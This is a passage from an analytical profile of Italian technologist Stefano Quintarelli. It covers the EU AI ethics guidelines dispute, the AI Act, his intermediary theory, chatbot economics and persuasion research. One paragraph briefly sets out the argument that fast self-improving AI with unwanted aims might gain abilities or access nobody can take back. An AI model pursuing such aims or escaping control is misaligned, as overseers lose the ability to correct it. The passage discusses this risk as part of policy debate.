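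Enrico Nardelli, a computer scientist in Rome who had congratulated Quintarelli on his appointment the year before, thought it jarring to sign a document and criticise it afterwards. But he asked whether the group had removed first "non-negotiable" and then "red lines", as Metzinger said. Quintarelli did not deny it. As far as he remembered, he said, nobody had recorded any dissent on the two phrases. He also recalled that the group had chosen the wording by consent from several options, after a discussion of a few minutes.

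Both sides accept that the wording changed but disagree about how hard anyone fought over it. Metzinger and Pachl describe heavy pressure from industry, while Quintarelli remembers a brief and uncontroversial choice. Both accounts could be true if most of the pressure came outside the full meetings. Metzinger's side has two witnesses, and a third member, the digital rights group Access Now, also pushed for red lines, according to *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group*. But all three wanted stricter rules and had reason to be dissatisfied.

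Whether the guidelines were too weak depends on what is in them. Metzinger exaggerated when he said that they contained no non-negotiable principles, since the final text describes human dignity as absolute and not to be balanced against other interests. But he was right that it forbids no specific use of AI, which leaves companies and public bodies to decide for themselves which uses are unacceptable. Tesio made the same point on the list after Quintarelli's reply. Under the guidelines, developers should not manipulate people "unjustifiably", and Tesio asked who decides when manipulation is justified. He considered the lack of non-negotiable principles a serious gap, reasonable only if the text was meant to start a debate about them. The thread ends with him asking Quintarelli for his opinion.

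Metzinger's account has spread more widely than Quintarelli's reply, which was posted in Italian to a mailing list and had little chance of reaching the same readers. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (2021), for instance, retells Metzinger's account as a striking case of ethics washing.

### From voluntary guidelines to binding law

The best evidence against the charge of ethics washing came too late to be included in the nine points. On 26 June 2019 the group published its second document, with 33 policy and investment recommendations. One, according to ALLAI's *Policy and Investment Recommendations for Trustworthy AI*, was to ban the mass scoring of individuals by AI. The members also asked the EU to consider binding duties, such as outside audits and checks before use, for systems that could seriously affect people's lives. The term "red lines" also returned, after being left out of the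 guidelines, an omission that *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019) considered significant. Access Now welcomed the ban on scoring but complained that the overriding aim was still to get AI into use as quickly as possible.

On the same day, companies and public bodies began to test the list of questions from the guidelines. The group published a revised version, known as ALTAI, in July 2020. In *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, Bayerl et al. (2026) compared ALTAI with principles that practitioners had drawn from their own projects and found much the same concerns, with different emphases.

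In February 2020, before the group had finished its work, the Commission published a White Paper, a policy document that prepares legislation. Two of the group's ethicists, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, protested in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, published by Tagesspiegel Background. They wrote that the Commission had drafted the paper without direct input from the experts, who had to read about it in the press. The White Paper left out autonomous weapons. The two concluded that the few ethicists in the group had been "nothing but a fig leaf". Their account bears out what Quintarelli had told Tesio, that the group supplied an input and the decision-makers were free to ignore it.

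The AI Act, the EU's binding regulation of 2024, nevertheless took much from the guidelines. Its preamble repeats the seven requirements. Several became legal duties for "high-risk" systems, which would probably include the council's housing software. These duties include human oversight, good data, transparency and robustness. Environmental well-being remained largely voluntary. The largest change was in enforcement, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover for forbidden uses. The Act also addresses some of the red lines that Metzinger had described. It bans social scoring, restricts facial recognition and obliges companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine, but it does not apply to military systems.

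Lawmakers did not adopt Tesio's approach, since the Act allows opaque systems unless a particular use is banned or fails to meet the rules for its level of risk. But his forecast of lax regulation is harder to defend. Metzinger's charge also holds up only in part. If companies hoped that ethics would replace law, they failed, but if they only wanted time, they got plenty, since the first bans took effect in February 2025, almost six years after the guidelines. It is uncertain how much of that delay the ethics debate caused. Pachl reported that the group had suspended its discussion of laws in November 2018 to finish the guidelines, but that accounts for only months, and EU legislation on this scale takes years in any case.

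## What has he done and argued about AI since then?

Since leaving Parliament in 2018, Quintarelli has advised, invested, taught and written. According to his profile at CEPS, a think tank, he is a senior adviser on digital policy there and a general partner of Rialto, a venture capital fund for companies that sell to other businesses. He has chaired an advisory group on advanced technologies for UN/CEFACT, the United Nations body that develops standards for electronic trade. He also sits on the leadership council of the Sustainable Development Solutions Network, through which universities and research institutes work on the UN's development goals. The CEPS profile lists him as a former professor of information systems and network security, though he still referred to "my courses" on his blog in December 2025. He discusses technology news on the radio every week. The 30 November episode,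 Radio Radicale's *Il miglior amico di Teheran* (2026), covered Jensen Huang's return to the chipmaker Nvidia, people's conversations with ChatGPT and stricter requirements for SPID.

### The power of the middleman

Quintarelli has published four books with Bollati Boringhieri and sits on its scientific committee. *Capitalismo immateriale* (2019) sets out his theory of the internet economy. *Intelligenza artificiale* (2020) is a multi-author introduction that he edited. *Internet fatta a pezzi* (2023), written with the internet policy expert Vittorio Bertola, describes how governments and large companies are splitting up the global network. He wrote the latest, *La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2026), with Emil Abirascid.

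Much of what he says about AI starts from the first book. Once a company has written a program, it can serve another customer for almost nothing, whereas a factory needs more wood for every extra chair. Economists call the cost of one more unit the marginal cost. When it is close to zero, production doesn't limit a company's growth, and the largest company can spread its fixed costs over more customers than any rival. Users also prefer a service that other people already use, so one or two companies tend to dominate the market.

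A hotel, for example, joins a booking site to reach travellers, who search there because other hotels have joined. Once most of its guests come through the site, the hotel cannot easily leave. The site's operator decides how high the hotel appears in the results, knows what guests looked at before they chose, and can raise its commission. At 15%, the operator earns €15 on a €100 room that it does not own.

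Quintarelli sees a new social conflict in this, with workers and traditional businesses both on the weaker side because the intermediary stands between them and their customers. He wants to make it easier to leave an intermediary by letting people take their data with them and letting rival services connect. Device neutrality is based on the same idea.

The theory explains why intermediaries become powerful better than it explains how long they stay powerful. Hotels can list their rooms on several sites at once, and users have abandoned large social networks before. A booking site also brings a small hotel guests it would never have reached, so the commission partly pays for a useful service. Intermediaries' power is most worrying where people can't use two services side by side, as with the app store on a phone.

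He applied the theory to AI when the New York Times sued Perplexity, whose search engine answers questions partly from newspaper articles, so readers may never visit the newspaper's site. Quintarelli (2025) expected the publisher's managers to settle for small short-term gains while others destroyed their business.

### SALAMI

On 24 November 2019 Quintarelli published a blog post that proposed replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI. He thought the usual term led people to credit software with human qualities, and that this would look silly under the new name, as when someone asks whether a SALAMI could have feelings.

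He announced the post on the Nexa list, where Angelo Raffaele Meo, a senior computer scientist in Turin, agreed in one word. Lo Tauro (2019) wrote that she was also trying out new definitions in her own field. "Giacomo" (2019), evidently the Giacomo Tesio who had argued with Quintarelli about the Ethics Guidelines, replied the next day. Giacomo liked the joke but thought "learning" was still too human a word. He also pointed out that these systems are software with bugs, not algorithms, which are abstract procedures. He proposed keeping the acronym but having it stand for "Systems Aiming to Likely Approximations through Mechanical Inferences".

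Tesio's version is more consistent. If "intelligence" is misleading because machines do not think, so is "learning", since training only adjusts a model's numbers until its output fits the data better. But engineers need a word for that process, and most of them use "learning" without thinking of a human student.

The writer Cory Doctorow used the joke in a March 2023 column. The fantasy novelist James Enge recommended the column in *Is this SALAMI Intelligent?* and credited the name to "an Italian ex-M.P."

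SALAMI works better as a joke than as an argument, because a silly name can't settle what a system is able to do. A brain is about a kilo and a half of fatty tissue, and asking whether fatty tissue can fall in love sounds just as ridiculous, though people do fall in love. It's also unclear whether the name "AI" is what draws people in. In December 2025 Quintarelli was alarmed by a survey in which a quarter of 13- to 17-year-olds had used a chatbot for mental health support in the past year. These teenagers were responding to kind answers at any hour, which the chatbot would have given them under any name.

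His proposals on that occasion were more practical. He supported a bill by the deputy Giulia Pastorella to limit a chatbot's memory of a minor to a few days, so that no relationship can form. He also thought that companies offering chatbots for psychological support should have the same responsibilities as professionals, but said they would not. He has continued to use the term AI, including in the title of his latest book.

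### Persuasion now or superintelligence later

On 5 December 2025 Quintarelli commented on a study of American voters. Talking to a politically biased chatbot had moved both Democrats and Republicans towards the other party's candidate more effectively than political advertisements do. The chatbots persuaded by citing facts and evidence, and the most persuasive ones made more false claims than the others. Quintarelli wrote that this worried him and that superintelligence, which he called "general space superintelligence in the pike position" (a diving term), did not. He argued that stories about the distant future distract people from what others are doing with the technology today. On Mastodon he describes himself as a "short/medium-termist", presumably a dig at longtermists, who give great moral weight to the far future.

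He was just as dismissive of fears about AI in September 2026, when headlines reported him calling the idea that it will exterminate humanity "nonsense" and the general alarm unjustified. Zazoom's *Intelligenza artificiale l'imprenditore Stefano Quintarelli* (2026) lists these headlines and carries part of an interview with the Corriere del Veneto, in which he says that AI acts "at a precognitive level" without people noticing.

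Experiments in 2026 confirmed that chatbots can be very persuasive. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was better than debate champions at changing minds and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. But in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) found that the hidden influence Quintarelli describes had much less effect. In their experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of one percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot argued openly.

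So he was right to worry about persuasion, but the greater danger may be a chatbot that argues openly and well. Open persuasion is easier to regulate, because voters know that someone is trying to convince them and a campaign first has to get them to talk to the chatbot. Still, the company behind a popular assistant could deliberately decide a close election with a covert effect of one point.

None of this shows that superintelligence is a distraction. In *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies asked the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. The usual argument for such a step is that AI systems already do part of the research that produces their successors, and if they come to do most of it, each generation could arrive faster than people can test the last one.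 A system with unwanted aims might then gain abilities or access that nobody can take back. People can support precautions without thinking this outcome is likely, because the precautions would have to be in place beforehand.

Quintarelli's main reply is about motives. In December 2025 he called AI companies "schizophrenic" for warning that superintelligence might destroy the world while begging lawmakers not to impose rules. That was a fair criticism of any company that did both, but it doesn't apply to the signers of the letter, who work in the industry and asked for government action. It also doesn't address whether the danger is real, since a company can be hypocritical about a real risk.

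His other reply, which the news agency ANSA reported in September 2026, was that things would probably happen more slowly than people expect. This looked doubtful as a forecast of what AI can do about two months later. By then Anthropic's model Claude had found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, as Understanding AI (2026) reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. His forecast may hold up better for jobs and institutions, which change more slowly than software.

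Quintarelli disagrees less with people who worry about AI catastrophe than his tone suggests. The same December, he listed biological weapons, one of their main fears, alongside scams and manipulated elections as possible consequences if Congress barred US states from regulating AI for ten years.

### Capital or rules?

Quintarelli often argues with Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister and head of the European Central Bank. Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness named heavy regulation as one reason why Europe trails in technology. Quintarelli wrote that Draghi wanted to abolish the AI Act, and doubted that he knew what was in it. (Draghi had in fact called for a pause in the rules on high-risk systems.)

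Quintarelli argued that Europe's problem is a lack of money rather than regulation. He noted that California, New York, Illinois and Colorado had all passed rules on automated decisions about workers, and nobody took this as a sign of American decline. He also argued that a market without rules favours the biggest companies, which are not European. OpenAI had just bought a Polish company for around 500 million. He took this as evidence that regulation had not stopped Europeans from building something valuable, and said they sold it to an American buyer because Americans have more money. He wanted Draghi to focus on letting banks, insurers and pension funds invest in innovation.

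To show the size of the gap, Quintarelli wrote that the United States invests twenty times as much as the EU, but he gave no source and did not say what kind of investment he meant. According to Draghi's report, venture capital funds in the EU raise 5% of the world total and American funds 52%, a ratio of about ten to one. Even a tenfold gap supports his argument, and counting American companies' enormous spending on data centres might bring the ratio closer to twenty. Quintarelli can be careless with numbers on his blog. On the same day, he put a €120 million fine on the social network X at 0.0003% of Elon Musk's fortune, which would make Musk worth €40 trillion.

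He has a financial interest in pension funds and insurers investing more in start-ups, because they would do so largely through venture funds such as Rialto. That doesn't mean he is wrong, and he presumably went into venture capital partly because he believed Europe needed it.

The bigger problem is that Draghi largely agrees with Quintarelli about money. Draghi's 2024 report called for €750 billion to €800 billion of additional investment a year and for reforms to bring more private savings into European companies. The two disagree about whether rules are also part of the cause. Investors put money where they expect companies to grow, so if regulation makes growth slower or less certain, it is partly responsible for the shortage of capital. Rules can also protect the largest companies, which have lawyers to handle compliance. The sale of one Polish company is weak evidence about firms that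 moved abroad or never started.

The timing supports Quintarelli on the AI Act. Its main duties for high-risk systems did not yet apply when he wrote, and Europe was behind long before lawmakers passed it. Older laws, such as the 2018 data protection regulation, are more plausible causes, as is the effort of selling in 27 countries with different legal systems.

### Who pays for the answers?

*Capitalismo immateriale* rests on the rule that serving one more person digital content, such as a web page, costs almost nothing. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, break that rule because every answer takes fresh computation on expensive chips. In December 2025, Quintarelli asked whether advertising, which has paid for most of the free internet, could cover that cost.

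His question comes down to arithmetic. If a service gives N answers, earns r from advertising on each, spends c to produce each and has fixed costs F, its profit is N × (r − c) − F. For a traditional website c is close to zero, so more visitors almost always help, and growth made the older platforms rich. Suppose instead that a chatbot earns one cent per answer and spends two. Until c falls below r, growth only adds to its losses. A billion answers lose €10 million before fixed costs, and two billion lose €20 million.

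He thought c might well fall, because the Chinese company DeepSeek was finding ways to run models with less computation, and Google, AMD and others were designing more efficient chips. If c fell, chatbots would stay free, funded by advertising. If it didn't, he expected them to become mainly a product for businesses. He compared them to web servers, which sold for a million dollars in 1995, before free open-source versions appeared. Suppliers would then make money by adapting smaller models to each customer, and data centre owners by renting out computing power.

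This argument overlooks the possibility that people and companies might pay for good models. Quintarelli described sales as meagre in December 2025, but businesses have bought a great deal more since. He was right that the economics differ from those of search engines. Whether that is a weakness depends on how much an answer is worth, and saving an hour of a programmer's time is worth far more than showing someone an advertisement.

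By May 2026 he was sure there was an AI bubble. "A bubble? Yes. Useless? No," he wrote on the Nexa list during a debate about an open letter, *Una visione realistica dell'Intelligenza Artificiale* (2026). He argued that models do not think but are very useful wherever an approximate result is good enough and a human stays "in the lead". He quoted an unnamed OpenAI executive as saying that models currently cost more than people. He expected speculation to add to the problem, though he thought some companies might raise enough from investors, whom he called "donors", to survive until the business paid for itself.

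His latest book takes up the same theme. In *La bolla dell'intelligenza artificiale e il futuro del potere tecnologico*, a review in the nationalist magazine Il Primato Nazionale, Filacchioni (2026) draws from the book a distinction between what happens to a technology and what happens to the companies that sell it. Railways, for example, kept carrying goods after the speculators who built them went bankrupt. The comparison is sound but hard to prove wrong, because it fits a large crash, a small one and a slow deflation equally well.

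Quintarelli has also looked into layoffs that companies blamed on AI, and in March 2026 he described several cases without giving names. One company dismissed hundreds of people just before its quarterly results, saying that AI would do their work, and rehired afterwards because it wanted "the human touch". It had booked the cost of those staff as restructuring, which kept it out of EBITDA, a measure of operating profit that investors watch closely. Another company closed its Italian office after an investment fund came in and its four founders had already left. He thought that companies often use AI as an excuse to keep investors from punishing them for a restructuring.

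Managers certainly have a motive to blame layoffs on AI, since "we are adopting AI" sounds better than "we hired too many people". But he picked the cases himself, and nobody can check them without the names. They show that some announcements are false, but not how many jobs AI has replaced.

### Plausible and right

In the September interview, Quintarelli said that AI "does not give a right answer, but a plausible one". A language model writes by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, or piece of a word. Nothing in that step checks whether the sentence is true, so a false statement can be as fluent as a true one. On the Nexa list, he avoided the word "errors" and called such false statements artefacts, which people take for errors because they read a meaning into the text.

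Giuseppe Attardi (2026), a computer scientist from Pisa, refused to sign the open letter the list was discussing. He granted that models work differently from a brain but didn't consider this a defect in itself. He thought what mattered was whether they could do the tasks people give them. In a longer reply he argued that choosing the next word is only the final, visible step. Before that, the model builds a representation of the text in many layers, including the meanings of words and the relations between them. He cited research by Anthropic in which a model writing a poem chose a rhyme well before reaching the end of the line. He also cited Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, who had described how Claude solved a problem through repeated rounds of exploration. Quintarelli objected to the examples, and Attardi answered that he meant them to show the procedure more than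 the result.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is a better test than either. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released it on 20 November 2026. He had guided the approach, but admitted that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", a remark quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The proof ran to 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Lean's checker accepts a line only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and what has already been proved, so a persuasive but false step fails. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) records that Lean's users certified the proof as correct the next day, after several independent checks. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports further computer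 checks that confirmed it.

Quintarelli's sentence is still true of the model alone. Coming from Claude didn't make the proof correct, and the checker would have tested a proof from a human or a random number generator in exactly the same way. But together, Claude and the checker produced a correct answer to one of the hardest questions in mathematics. The checker could only accept or reject, so Claude and Alpöge had to find the argument themselves, building on earlier mathematics. "Plausible" understates how good Claude's guesses were. The proof also raises doubts about his condition that a human stay in the lead, since by the end the human was no longer leading and a program guaranteed the result.

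Most questions have no such checker. In the same interview, Quintarelli mentioned that some people already want to use AI to prevent murders. Suppose a model flags a man as a likely killer, the police watch him, and nobody dies. The police may have prevented a murder, or the man may never have been dangerous. No one can tell which, because no one can observe what he would have done if the police hadn't watched him.
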